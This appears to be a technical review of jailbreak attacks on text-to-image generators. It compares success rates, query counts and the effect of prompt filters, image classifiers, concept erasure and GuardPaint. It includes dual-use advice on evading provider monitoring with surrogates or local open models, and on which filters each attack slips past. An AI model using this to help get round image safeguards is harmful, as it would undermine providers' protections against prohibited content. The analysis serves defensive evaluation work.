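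FGD-Jail also uses surrogates, two public filters and CLIP, to evaluate up to about 1,000 candidates per prompt (20 in each of 50 generations). Li and colleagues also prepared 1,676 possible changes and graded them once, so the search could reuse the grades for every prompt.

Even an attack designed to query its target can run on a surrogate. Li and colleagues allowed SneakyPrompt 60 queries per prompt but sent them to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its built-in filter, then tested the finished prompts on six pipelines, none of which used that filter. An attacker who works this way sends the real target no queries during the search, but gives up the main benefit of a query-based search, which is feedback from the filter the prompt has to pass.

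### Why the query counts disagree

Wen and colleagues measured the queries of several attacks, and their figures are far higher than those from other teams.

| Attack | Queries per prompt, Wen and colleagues | Queries to the target per prompt, other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Up to 39.96 | 2.07 to 17.9, Jiang and colleagues |
| JailFuzzer | 29.55 | 2.01 to 15.45, *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* |
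| MMA-Diffusion | About 10 | None, Jiang and colleagues |
| CRACK | 6 | – |

Differences in the defences probably explain part of the gap. Wen and colleagues left the generator's built-in filter on and, on Stable Diffusion, added a second filter, while the other two teams mostly tested one safeguard at a time. JailFuzzer also improves as it collects successes on other prompts, so its average depends on how many prompts it works through together. The MMA-Diffusion figures can't measure the same quantity, because in the version Jiang and colleagues ran, the attack sends nothing to the target until the prompt is finished.

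CRACK's figure of six queries is the hardest to interpret. Wen and colleagues define a query as a request to the image generator, but they explain the six as three rounds, each with one evaluation by the Defense Agent and one by the Judge Agent. Neither evaluation is necessarily a request to the target. They also leave out any attempts needed to train the small network that chooses CRACK's strategies. The figure is therefore weak evidence that CRACK is less conspicuous than its rivals.

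A low average query count can also mean that an attack stops early. In tests by Jiang and colleagues against a text classifier, SneakyPrompt averaged fewer queries on the NSFW-56k prompts than on the short ones, but it also failed more often. If the averages include failed attempts, it used slightly more queries per success on the NSFW-56k prompts (about 13) than on the short ones (about 12).

An attacker also needs more queries when the picture has to match the request more closely. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* varied the CLIP similarity that JailFuzzer must reach before it stops. The attack needed an average of 4.1 queries at a threshold of 0.22, 7.0 at the usual threshold of 0.26, and 23.2 at 0.30, where the bypass rate also fell from 100% to 91%.

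Better feedback reduces the number of queries an attack needs. MIND averaged 14.3 queries on SDXL in tests by its developers, Yang and colleagues. That average rose to 25.0 without MIND's running estimate of the target's defences, to 23.4 with a simple success-or-failure signal, and only to 15.4 without its memory of earlier successes. Removing JailFuzzer's memory had a larger effect, raising its average from 7.0 to 12.1 queries and cutting its bypass rate from 100% to 82%.

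### What a provider can see

OpenAI monitors the use of its image service and suspends some accounts, so a long run of blocked queries could get the attacker suspended. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* gives this as one reason for ranking candidate prompts before sending any. On DALL·E 3, JailFuzzer still needed an average of about 15 queries per target prompt, with a standard deviation of about 19. At that average, a list of 100 target prompts would take roughly 1,500 queries. JailFuzzer's settings allow up to 54 attempts per target prompt, and those that come near this limit are the most likely to attract attention.

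Training can move the queries to an earlier stage without removing them. Submitting the 132,000 rewrites behind PromptTune's training data to a commercial service, for example, would be hard to hide. An attacker would probably train against a surrogate instead and accept that some prompts might not transfer.

An attack with no trial queries can still leave evidence. Ring-A-Bell's finished prompt is a string of meaningless tokens, which would look odd to anyone reading the logs. A fluent prompt is less conspicuous, but an attacker who had a hosted language model write it has shown the prohibited request to a second company, which may also monitor its users. An attacker with a suitable computer can avoid this by running an open model locally.

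### A language model that will cooperate

Refusal is a problem only for attacks that use a language model to write prompts, because many developers train their models to refuse such requests. A program that swaps tokens has no such training. FGD-Jail also uses a language model, but only to estimate how risky a prompt looks. A model used this way is meant to read prohibited text, so refusal is not a problem.

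*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* rules out GPT-4V, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 because of their safeguards, just as Wen and colleagues left GPT-4 and Qwen 3 out of CRACK. Both teams describe the excluded models as more advanced or more powerful than the ones they used, so the constraint seems to leave the attacker with somewhat less capable models.

It is unclear how much this loss matters. Wen and colleagues report only marginal changes in performance when they ran CRACK on other language models. JailFuzzer worked with open models of 13 billion parameters. One was Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2, so a model family that is unsuitable in one version may be usable in another. PromptTune needed only Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary open model.

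Yang and colleagues compared two language models as the prompt writer for MIND: an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Vicuna with seven billion. On sexual content, Vicuna had the higher success rate in six of 16 test settings and Llama in five, with five ties. They suggest that Vicuna sometimes did better because its weaker safety training let it explore more widely, but this is doubtful because Llama was the model advertised as uncensored. The comparison suggests that a small model is enough if it does not refuse the task.

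Besides the writer, MIND uses a model with 235 billion parameters to judge the images and a third model to work out which concept caused a failure. The team ran its experiments on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, but the judge would need about 118 GB even at four bits per parameter, so it probably ran on other hardware, such as a hosted service. Copying this set-up would cost far more than running the writer alone.

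Some attacks use models with strong safeguards. Deng and Chen used GPT-4 for DACA, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for PGJ. Li and colleagues ran both attacks with GPT-5.4 in 2026 and report no refusals. This counts against treating safeguards as a general barrier, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 accepted every request. If the model refused and the program submitted the refusal as a prompt, a filter might well accept it, and the resulting picture would be harmless.

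The type of task may explain the difference. DACA and PGJ give the model fixed instructions to describe a scene in separate parts or replace sensitive expressions, whereas CRACK and JailFuzzer require a model to discuss prohibited material over several rounds and plan how to get that material past a filter. If so, the constraint applies mainly to the more elaborate attacks, and open models that comply with their prompts have already been found.

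### Published code and borrowed prompts

An attacker without a background in AI can find nonsense words by running someone else's program, so Zhang and colleagues' argument that these words are too difficult for such people holds only for working them out by hand. In their comparison, Li and colleagues used the official code for SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, which both search over tokens, and kept most of the original settings. A person can therefore use these attacks without understanding the method in detail.

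Running the code still takes a suitable graphics card and enough technical ability to install the software and obtain the models. Li and colleagues are specialists who do this routinely, so their experience is weak evidence of what a beginner could manage.

The same reservation applies to LLM-based attacks. DACA's official code includes a graphical interface, which Li and colleagues bypassed only because they wanted to process prompts in bulk. JailFuzzer assumes that the attacker can develop language-model agents, which takes more expertise than running a finished search program. The developers have since published the code, so a later user can skip most of that work. The skill required differs more clearly between inventing an attack and using one than between the two families.

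An attacker who reuses published results can need even less. U3-Attack produces replacements for sensitive words that work independently of the rest of the prompt, and its developers published a set of them. Li and colleagues applied this set to their own 150 prompts without repeating the search, but only 13% to 15% of the resulting prompts passed the filters.

Attackers can also reuse other people's successful prompts, a scenario that *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* tests. When resubmitted to DALL·E 3, 68% to 70% of JailFuzzer's successful prompts passed again. Attackers who borrow a prompt need no search, language model or expertise, but they can only request what the prompt already describes.

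Li and colleagues plan to release FGD-Jail's core program under a research-only licence, but will give the prepared changes, the prohibited source prompts and any scripts for commercial services only to verified researchers. A skilled attacker could rebuild the restricted parts, so the restriction mainly hinders people who depend on ready-made tools, the group Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

### Doing without either family

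An attacker may not need an automated method. Mustafa and colleagues' handwritten prompts came within about 15 percentage points of the strongest automated attack, but this was on an old model that may be easier to attack than current services.

As another baseline, Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 produce 10,000 random paraphrases of prohibited prompts, without a strategy or feedback. They counted the paraphrases that passed every filter and gave an image with a CLIP similarity above 0.26. The last column below shows the average number of attempts per success if every paraphrase had the same chance.

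| Filters in place | Paraphrases that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.3% | 8 |
| Text and image | 2.7% | 37 |
| Text, image, and a filter that examines both together | 0.4% | 250 |

Against a text filter alone, random rewording is competitive with many of the attacks above in the number of queries it needs. Against three layers, it becomes slow and conspicuous, and an attack that learns from its failures has a clear advantage. The calculation underestimates the number of queries needed for difficult requests, because paraphrasing works much more often for some prompts than for others.

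In tests by Jiang and colleagues, between 9% and 53% of pornographic prompts passed the filter without rewording, depending on the prompt set and which of three filters was used. Some of these prompts may not have produced a prohibited picture. Still, an attacker who would accept any such picture could submit many different requests and keep whatever came back. In most attack papers, the program has the harder task of obtaining a picture close to one particular request.

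An attacker can also avoid the safeguards by using an open model. To obtain reference images for their measurements, Yang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 without its safety filters, and the JailFuzzer team did the same with three versions of Stable Diffusion. They needed no jailbreak, because whoever runs the model decides which filters to attach. Concept erasure is harder to undo because it changes the model itself, but an attacker can choose a model without it. A jailbreak is mainly useful to someone who wants the quality of a commercial generator or has no computer that can run an open one.

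## Which defences stop which family

Researchers also disagree about how easily defences catch each family. Tests with real filters mostly don't support the common view that strings of odd tokens are easy to detect while fluent rewriting gets through. In one test, a text classifier stopped nearly all of DACA's fluent prompts but little more than half of MMA-Diffusion's token strings. Perplexity measurements do support the common view, and Wen and colleagues write that text filters and joint text-image filters easily intercept SneakyPrompt's nonsensical replacements.

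### Perplexity as a warning sign

Perplexity should separate the two families, since token searches often produce meaningless strings and language models write fluent text.

Yang and colleagues, who developed MIND, used GPT-2, an early open language model, to measure the perplexity of each attack's successful prompts.

| Attack | What proposes the text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | Language model | 49 |
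| Metaphor-based attack | Language model | 64 |
| MIND (with Llama 3.1) | Language model | 317 |
| JailFuzzer | Language model | 488 |
| SneakyPrompt | Token search | 2,569 |
| MMA-Diffusion | Token search | 5,397 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Token search | 10,556 |

Huang and colleagues had earlier measured four of these attacks and found the same order. Wen and colleagues report that CRACK's perplexity was lowest, at 29.78, when the filter was an image classifier. The three token searches had far higher perplexity than CRACK in their tests too.

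A perplexity threshold of 1,000 separates the averages in the table, but a filter that used it would separate individual prompts less well, because a few extreme values can dominate an average. If nine out of ten SneakyPrompt prompts had a perplexity of 100 and the tenth had 24,790, the average would still be 2,569, and the filter would catch only the tenth.

Neither team put a perplexity filter in front of a generator, so their figures don't measure how many attacks it would stop or how many harmless requests it would reject. It could reject many harmless requests, because people often write image prompts as lists of subjects, styles and camera terms, which may be much less predictable to a language model than sentences. An attacker can also adapt. SneakyPrompt lost only about five percentage points against a text classifier when its developers limited it to common English words, and FGD-Jail's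 objective already penalises damage to the wording.

### Two comparisons across defences

Yang and colleagues tested MIND and six earlier attacks on 95 sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts written by real users. They applied most of the defences to Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attack counted as successful if NudeNet detected nudity in an image that the defences had let through. The table gives the ASR in per cent. "Metaphor" is the metaphor-based attack, and MIND again uses Llama 3.1.

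| Defence or service | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | DACA | Metaphor | JailFuzzer | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 96.84 | 29.47 | 15.79 | 14.74 | 27.37 | 64.21 | 100 |
| Text classifier | 42.11 | 28.42 | 4.21 | 1.05 | 24.21 | 28.42 | 88.42 |
| Qwen3Guard (language model) | 100 | 25.26 | 48.42 | 23.16 | 30.53 | 67.37 | 100 |
| Image classifier | 95.79 | 37.89 | 53.68 | 17.89 | 15.79 | 37.89 | 100 |
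| CLIP-based image classifier | 76.84 | 27.37 | 38.95 | 12.63 | 28.42 | 40.00 | 98.95 |
| Safety Checker | 49.47 | 20.00 | 2.11 | 5.26 | 12.63 | 12.63 | 86.32 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) | 35.79 | 6.32 | 9.47 | 5.26 | 3.16 | 7.37 | 51.58 |
| ESD | 20.00 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 3.16 | 2.11 | 5.26 | 36.84 |
| SafeGen | 14.74 | 3.16 | 2.11 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 9.47 | 26.32 |
| SafetyDPO | 38.95 | 5.26 | 11.58 | 6.32 | 10.53 | 9.47 | 52.63 |
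| Safety Checker and SLD | 35.79 | 7.37 | 9.47 | 5.26 | 8.42 | 8.42 | 46.32 |
| Safety Checker, text classifier and SLD | 4.21 | 5.26 | 2.11 | 0 | 4.21 | 7.37 | 18.95 |
| SDXL | 63.16 | 5.26 | 44.21 | 9.47 | 16.84 | 18.95 | 97.89 |
| Wan-2.5 | 30.53 | 9.47 | 1.05 | 6.32 | 2.11 | 9.47 | 91.58 |
| Seedream-5.0 | 32.63 | 2.11 | 8.42 | 4.21 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 86.32 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 22.11 | 1.05 | 13.68 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 5.26 | 70.52 |

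The table has no row for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without a defence, so a low figure may mean that the defence worked or that the attack's prompts rarely produce nudity even without one. Comparing rows helps for MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and DACA, which don't use the target's responses. Their prompts were presumably the same for every defence, so a large difference between two rows should reflect the defences. The other attacks adapt to the target, so their prompts probably changed from row to row.

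Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept the model's own Safety Checker on and added one external filter at a time. Four of these filters also appear in the MIND tests. The next table gives the ASR for newly written prompts based on I2P requests, with Q16 as the judge.

| Added filter or service | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | DACA | PGJ | JailFuzzer | CRACK |
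|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 63.23 | 52.36 | 11.56 | 16.36 | 46.39 | 68.13 | 99.30 |
| Text classifier | 61.23 | 61.23 | 5.30 | 3.60 | 44.12 | 78.30 | 90.23 |
| Image classifier | 70.16 | 92.13 | 55.10 | 34.63 | 65.96 | 85.16 | 95.16 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 60.15 | 80.35 | 15.63 | 25.63 | 66.95 | 81.23 | 88.96 |
| Joint text-image classifier | 12.01 | 46.64 | 33.61 | 30.03 | 24.56 | 43.30 | 83.01 |
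| DALL·E 3 (own safeguards) | 21.03 | 25.69 | 13.46 | 15.01 | 22.09 | 15.63 | 43.57 |

These results contradict the claim that filters easily intercept SneakyPrompt. On I2P, it was the most successful of the six earlier attacks against the joint classifier, with a success rate of 46.64%. On NSFW-200, a set of sexual prompts that Wen and colleagues judged with NudeNet, it was the most successful earlier attack against the keyword list and the text classifier.

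Some numbers in the paper's text also disagree with its table. For NSFW-200, the text gives CRACK's ASR as 66.35% against the joint classifier and 64.25% against the CLIP-based one, but the table has 76.35% and 74.25%. The text puts the best earlier result against the joint classifier at 33.63%, while the table has Ring-A-Bell at 43.13%. The table is probably more reliable, because a later passage also gives 74.25% as CRACK's lowest result across the five filters.

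### Filters that read the prompt

A keyword list catches attacks that don't avoid the listed words, however odd or fluent the rest of the prompt is. In the MIND tests, MMA-Diffusion, which excludes sensitive words from its search, succeeded on 92 of the 95 prompts against the keyword list. Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't exclude them, succeeded on 15 prompts against the keyword list and 51 against the image classifier, which checks only the image. The difference was similar in the CRACK tests, where Ring-A-Bell's success rate was 11.56% against the keyword list and 55.10% against the image classifier.

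The text classifier learned from labelled examples, so it can also react to sensitive descriptions that contain no listed word. In the MIND tests, DACA succeeded 22 times against Qwen3Guard and once against the classifier. Ring-A-Bell's successes fell from 46 to four, and MMA-Diffusion's from 95 to 40. DACA describes the visible parts of a scene at length, which may give the classifier a lot of familiar language. A meaningless string probably resembles nothing in the training examples, so the classifier may label it almost arbitrarily.

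The CRACK results on I2P are consistent with this. With the text classifier in place, DACA and Ring-A-Bell had about a tenth of the ASR they had with the image classifier. PGJ, which also writes readable prompts, kept two-thirds of its ASR, and MMA-Diffusion kept nearly nine-tenths. DACA wasn't as weak on every kind of request. It succeeded against the text classifier for 22.16% of the prompts in NSFW-200 and 34.12% of those in UnsafeDiff, a set of violent, gory and discriminatory requests. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite order with their own prompts, where a text classifier stopped MMA-Diffusion more often than it stopped a simple rewriter.

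Qwen3Guard's results in the MIND tests give little support to the expectation that a language model used as a filter will be better at recognising what a fluent prompt is asking for. DACA did better against Qwen3Guard than against any other defence in those tests, although its success rate was a modest 23.16%. Qwen3Guard also did not stop MMA-Diffusion on any of the 95 requests, perhaps because a string of unrelated tokens expresses no intention that the filter could object to. The tests didn't include the original prompts, so Qwen3Guard may be too lenient about sexual image requests in general. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged more than half of PGJ's altered prompts, so the weakness may lie in Qwen3Guard rather than in language model filters generally.

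Yang and colleagues got a somewhat different result with violent prompts. They sent 100 of them through Qwen3Guard and through GuardT2I, a filter designed for adversarial prompts, and used Q16 as the judge.

| Attack | ASR with Qwen3Guard | ASR with GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 76% | 50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 51% | 64% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 45% | 8% |
| DACA | 17% | 5% |
| Metaphor-based attack | 25% | 24% |
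| JailFuzzer | 41% | 41% |

GuardT2I was much better than Qwen3Guard at stopping the three attacks that never query the target. It had no clear advantage against the three that do, and one of them, SneakyPrompt, did better against GuardT2I than against Qwen3Guard. A filter can evidently be good at recognising finished attack prompts and still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries again after each rejection.

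### Filters that examine the picture

An output filter's effect depends mainly on which images it recognises, whatever the wording of the prompt. In the MIND tests, both families did worse against the Safety Checker than against the less strict image classifier. Switching from the classifier to the Safety Checker reduced MMA-Diffusion's successes on the 95 prompts from 91 to 47, Ring-A-Bell's from 51 to 2, and DACA's from 17 to 5.

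These tests used NudeNet to judge whether an attack succeeded, so a provider using it as the output filter with the same settings would have blocked every successful attack. It would also have blocked some harmless images, but neither study estimates how many. The high success rates are therefore evidence against the particular image classifiers tested, and much weaker evidence against output filtering in general.

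Success rates also vary by filter within the LLM-based family. Wen and colleagues tested each of CRACK's five rewriting strategies separately on NSFW-200. Replacing sensitive content with metaphors succeeded 65.39% of the time against the image classifier but 53.04% against the joint classifier, which compares the text with the picture. Spreading the request over a longer passage of reasoning succeeded 71.23% of the time against the keyword list but 55.89% against the image classifier. The longer text hid the request from the keyword list, but the image classifier could still recognise what the generator drew.

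Filters that examine images also make a successful prompt less reliable, as SneakyPrompt reported. Wen and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had already worked. On Stable Diffusion with the keyword list, 96.01% of SneakyPrompt's prompts and 83.16% of DACA's worked again, compared with 11.23% and 8.63% on DALL·E 3, whose safeguards are unknown. An attacker may therefore need many attempts to reuse a working prompt on such a service.

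### Changes to the generator

Concept erasure and related methods had the most consistent effect on the earlier attacks. In the MIND tests, ESD, which retrains the generator to remove a chosen concept, held MMA-Diffusion to a 20% success rate and each of the other five earlier attacks to 5.26% or less. SafeGen held MMA-Diffusion to 14.74%. MMA-Diffusion succeeded in more than a third of its attempts against both SLD and SafetyDPO, which trains the generator to prefer safe pictures, but the other five attacks each succeeded less than 12% of the time.

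These methods probably work against both families because they remove most of the generator's ability to draw a subject, whether the prompt is fluent text or a token string. MMA-Diffusion may do best against them because it optimises its prompt to match the embedding of the original request, which steers the weakened generator most strongly towards the subject.

Yang and colleagues also reported results under a stricter rule that required the image to have a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26 with the request. MIND's ASR fell from 86.32% to 77.89% against the Safety Checker, and from 51.58% to 38.95% against SLD. About a quarter of the original successes against SLD showed nudity but missed the similarity threshold, compared with a tenth against the Safety Checker. A change to the generator can thus make an attack less useful even when the attack still produces a prohibited image.

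Protection against one subject may not carry over to another. With SLD in place, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 6.32% of the sexual prompts and 58% of the violent ones. Different judges scored the two sets, which may explain part of the gap. But if the same judges are right about MMA-Diffusion, this doesn't explain much of it, because MMA-Diffusion's success rate was lower on violent prompts (20%) than on sexual ones (35.79%). A provider would have to test each prohibited subject separately.

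### Why stacking helps

With the Safety Checker, the text classifier and SLD combined, none of the six earlier attacks reached 8%. This is a smaller improvement than it seems, because SLD alone held four of the six below 8% and ESD alone held five. The extra layers helped most against MMA-Diffusion, which had 34 successes against SLD alone and four against the full stack.

Nearly all of that improvement came from the text classifier. Adding only the Safety Checker to SLD left MMA-Diffusion at 34 successes, and the results for Ring-A-Bell and DACA didn't change either. The two safeguards evidently overlapped. SLD may weaken the visual features that the Safety Checker detects, so that images NudeNet still classifies as explicit fall below the checker's thresholds.

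The text classifier, in contrast, caught prompts that the other two defences missed. Used alone, it left MMA-Diffusion with 42.11% of the 95 prompts. If its verdicts had been independent of what happened later, about 14 of the 34 successes should have survived its addition:

$$34\times 0.4211\approx 14.3.$$

Only four succeeded. A prompt probably needs a strong sexual meaning to produce nudity despite SLD, and that meaning makes it easier for the classifier to recognise. Weakening the meaning helps the prompt pass the classifier but makes the generator less likely to produce nudity. Four successes are a small number, but the difference from 14 is large.

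The random paraphrases in the CRACK tests also succeeded less often with each added filter. Wen and colleagues say this decline closely matches the exponential decline their theory predicts. That can't be checked, because they don't report how many paraphrases the image filter and the joint filter would each let through on its own.

An adaptive attack can still get through the three-part stack. MIND succeeded on 18 of the 95 prompts, and on 23 when Vicuna wrote the prompts instead of Llama. Wen and colleagues conclude that providers should design their filters together and test them against directed attacks. That advice seems sound, but they also recommend making the filters' safe regions, the sets of prompts that each accepts, overlap more tightly. Taken literally, this would help the attacker, because stacked filters protect best when they make different mistakes about harmful prompts.

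### Commercial services

The commercial services in the MIND tests were Alibaba's Wan-2.5, ByteDance's Seedream-5.0 and Google's Gemini-3-pro. Of the six earlier attacks, MMA-Diffusion was the most successful on all three services, with success rates of 22.11% to 32.63%. None of the others exceeded 14% on any service. MMA-Diffusion's prompts contain improbable text, so the services evidently didn't reject every such prompt. A perplexity check might therefore have stopped MMA-Diffusion, but not MIND, which succeeded on 70.52% to 91.58% of the prompts.

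SDXL, which Yang and colleagues list beside these services, is an open model. MMA-Diffusion drops from 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Qwen3Guard to 63.16% on SDXL, perhaps because its prompts fit the new model less well. The commercial results are ambiguous in the same way, because without a test of the unaltered prompts, blocked attacks can't be separated from prompts that transfer badly.

In the CRACK tests on DALL·E 3, the best earlier attack varied by prompt set. SneakyPrompt led on I2P with 25.69%, MMA-Diffusion on UnsafeDiff with 25.30%, and PGJ on NSFW-200 with 26.05%. Neither family had a consistent advantage against DALL·E 3's safeguards.

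### Repairing the image during generation

A newer defence, *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), tries to change the unsafe part of a picture while the generator is still working on it. It adds two models to an unmodified image generator. An auditor checks the partly finished image near the end of denoising and marks any region that seems to show nudity or violence. An inpainting model, which fills in a selected part of a picture, then generates five candidate replacements for that region.

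The auditor scores each replacement $i$ as

$$u_i=\max(S_i-S_0-\delta,\,0)\cdot \mathbf 1[P_i\ge\tau_P]\cdot \mathbf 1[F_i\ge\tau_F]\cdot B_i.$$

$S_0$ and $S_i$ are the safety scores before and after the repair, and $\delta=0.01$ is the smallest improvement that counts. $P_i$ measures visual quality, and $F_i$ measures how well the picture still fits the prompt. Each bold $\mathbf 1$ is one if the score reaches its threshold $\tau$ and zero otherwise, so a repair that misses either threshold scores zero. $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair has suppressed the unsafe content.

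Suppose the original region has a safety score of 0.30. One repair raises it to 0.80 but no longer fits the prompt, so its total is zero. Another raises it to 0.70, passes both tests and has a confidence of 0.9. Its total is $(0.70-0.30-0.01)\times0.9\approx0.35$, and GuardPaint uses it. If every repair scores zero, GuardPaint keeps the original region, and the user receives the unsafe picture unless a separate output filter stops it.

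Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint on prompts from both families. These are the results that their text reports as exact figures:

| Generator | Attack | ASR without GuardPaint | ASR with GuardPaint | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
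| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the defence reduced the success rates of a fluent attack and a token search by almost the same proportion, as expected from a method that examines the image. It was much less effective on the newer FLUX.1-dev. On SDXL, the success rate fell by only a quarter, although Dhoot and colleagues describe the result as near zero.

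The evidence for equal protection is weak. The team took the figures without GuardPaint from *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and moderation tools, instead of running the undefended generators themselves. Because the rates are so low, a small difference between the tests could account for part of the improvement. The team also lists PGJ among its attacks, but its description and citation match Jailbreaking Prompt Attack, a search over embeddings. DACA may therefore be the only LLM-based attack in the comparison.

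GuardPaint's auditor correctly labelled 97% of the safe images in a held-out test, which suggests that it would raise a false alarm for roughly 30 of every 1,000 harmless pictures if it acted on the label alone. It also acts on a separate risk score, so the true number may be higher. A false alarm can change part of a picture that needed no repair, though it doesn't lead to a refusal. One of the team's examples is a request for a painting of a classical nude sculpture, although the labelling rules for the auditor's training images count such art as safe.

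GuardPaint adds only one extra check at each audited step for harmless requests that raise no alarm. On a professional graphics card, a repair takes about seven to eight seconds per audited step with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, and about 20 seconds with FLUX.1-dev. The auditor missed 22% of the nude images and 11% of the violent ones in its own test. The attack prompts came from methods that weren't designed to evade GuardPaint, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the auditor directly.

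## Which family succeeds more often on image generators

Neither family consistently has higher published success rates. The same attack can rank first in one test and last in another, often because the tests use different filters, judges or prompts.

Li and colleagues compared their own attack, FGD-Jail, with five earlier ones on the same 150 prompts. Of these, 120 asked for adult content and 30 covered violence, politics, racial discrimination and false depictions. The team paired each of two prompt filters, the text classifier DistilBert-NSFW and the language model ShieldGemma, with each of three generators. The table shows the ASR-4 in per cent for the six resulting pipelines, as judged by MHSC. The last column is a simple average.

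| Attack | Family | DistilBert, SD 1.5 | DistilBert, SD 3.5 | DistilBert, SDXL | ShieldGemma, SD 1.5 | ShieldGemma, SD 3.5 | ShieldGemma, SDXL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | LLM-based | 6.67 | 10.67 | 6.00 | 13.33 | 17.33 | 10.67 | 10.8 |
| PGJ | LLM-based | 28.67 | 28.00 | 20.67 | 18.00 | 19.33 | 12.67 | 21.2 |
| SneakyPrompt | Search-based | 17.33 | 13.33 | 14.67 | 7.33 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 10.9 |
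| MMA-Diffusion | Search-based | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 30.67 | 12.67 | 16.00 | 10.6 |
| U3-Attack | Search-based | 12.67 | 12.00 | 10.67 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 11.2 |
| FGD-Jail | Search-based | 50.00 | 35.33 | 18.67 | 32.00 | 25.33 | 14.00 | 29.2 |

FGD-Jail has the highest average, but PGJ and MMA-Diffusion each beat it on one of the SDXL pipelines. PGJ is clearly the best of the five earlier attacks. The other four, one LLM-based and three search-based, have averages within 0.7 points of one another, so an attack's family predicts very little about how often it succeeds in these results.

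An attack's success rate can also vary widely between pipelines, which its average doesn't show. MMA-Diffusion almost never succeeds against DistilBert-NSFW, but against ShieldGemma it is the best earlier attack on two of the three generators. U3-Attack has nearly the same average, but its success rate stays between 8% and 13% on every pipeline.

Many of the gaps are too small to interpret. With 150 prompts, a success rate near 15% has a sampling margin of about six points either way, and the random noise in image generation adds more uncertainty. On SDXL with DistilBert-NSFW, when the other judge, Q16, scored the images, U3-Attack succeeded on 20 prompts with one image per prompt and on 18 with four. That would be impossible if the four images included the first one, so the two figures probably come from separate runs.

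### Passing the filter and getting the picture

The next table gives the ShieldGemma results as counts out of 150 prompts. The number of prompts that pass is the same for every generator because ShieldGemma examines only the text.

| Attack | Passed ShieldGemma | Succeeded on SD 1.5 | Succeeded on SD 3.5 | Succeeded on SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 89 | 20 | 26 | 16 |
| PGJ | 56 | 27 | 29 | 19 |
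| SneakyPrompt | 49 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 48 | 46 | 19 | 24 |
| U3-Attack | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| FGD-Jail | 74 | 48 | 38 | 21 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA has the highest bypass rate, with 59.33% of its prompts passing the filter. Only 13.33% succeed, so fewer than a quarter of the prompts that pass produce a prohibited image. MMA-Diffusion has the second-lowest bypass rate, at 32.00%, but nearly every prompt that passes also succeeds, giving it a success rate of 30.67%. It succeeds more than twice as often as DACA and on only two fewer prompts than FGD-Jail.

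Li and colleagues explain that attacks like DACA preserve enough of the text to get past the filter but lose the visual concept that the generator needs. MMA-Diffusion optimises for what the generator will draw, but the filter stops most of its prompts. SneakyPrompt doesn't fit this division because, although it is search-based, the prompts it gets past the filter succeed about as rarely as DACA's.

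### The surrogate's part

MMA-Diffusion's success falls from 30.67% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.67% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, although the same 48 prompts pass the same filter. Li and colleagues optimised these prompts on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines several text encoders, so one encoder may map a string of tokens to the intended meaning while the others map it to a different one.

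DACA and PGJ did slightly better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on 1.5, and U3-Attack did equally well on both. This is evidence against another possible explanation for MMA-Diffusion's drop on 3.5, that the newer model generates prohibited content less readily. On SDXL, most attacks did worse than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the surrogate probably explains only part of MMA-Diffusion's drop there.

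Stable Diffusion 1.5 was therefore a favourable target for MMA-Diffusion and for SneakyPrompt, which also used it during its search. Li and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. Without the two Stable Diffusion 1.5 pipelines, MMA-Diffusion's average falls from 10.6% to 7.5%, and the averages of the other four earlier attacks change by about one percentage point or less.

FGD-Jail needs surrogates too, and its developers repeated the search with only one of its two surrogate filters at a time.

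| Surrogate filter | Passed DistilBert-NSFW | Passed ShieldGemma | Average ASR-4, MHSC | Average ASR-4, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 80.00% | 10.67% | 25.22% | 28.56% |
| Language model only | 66.00% | 43.33% | 29.67% | 32.23% |
| Both | 75.33% | 49.33% | 29.22% | 33.34% |

A search guided only by the classifier succeeds far more often against another classifier than against a language model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its ASR-4 is 59.33% with DistilBert-NSFW and 8.67% with ShieldGemma. This difference is wider than the gap between the best and worst attacks on any of the six pipelines.

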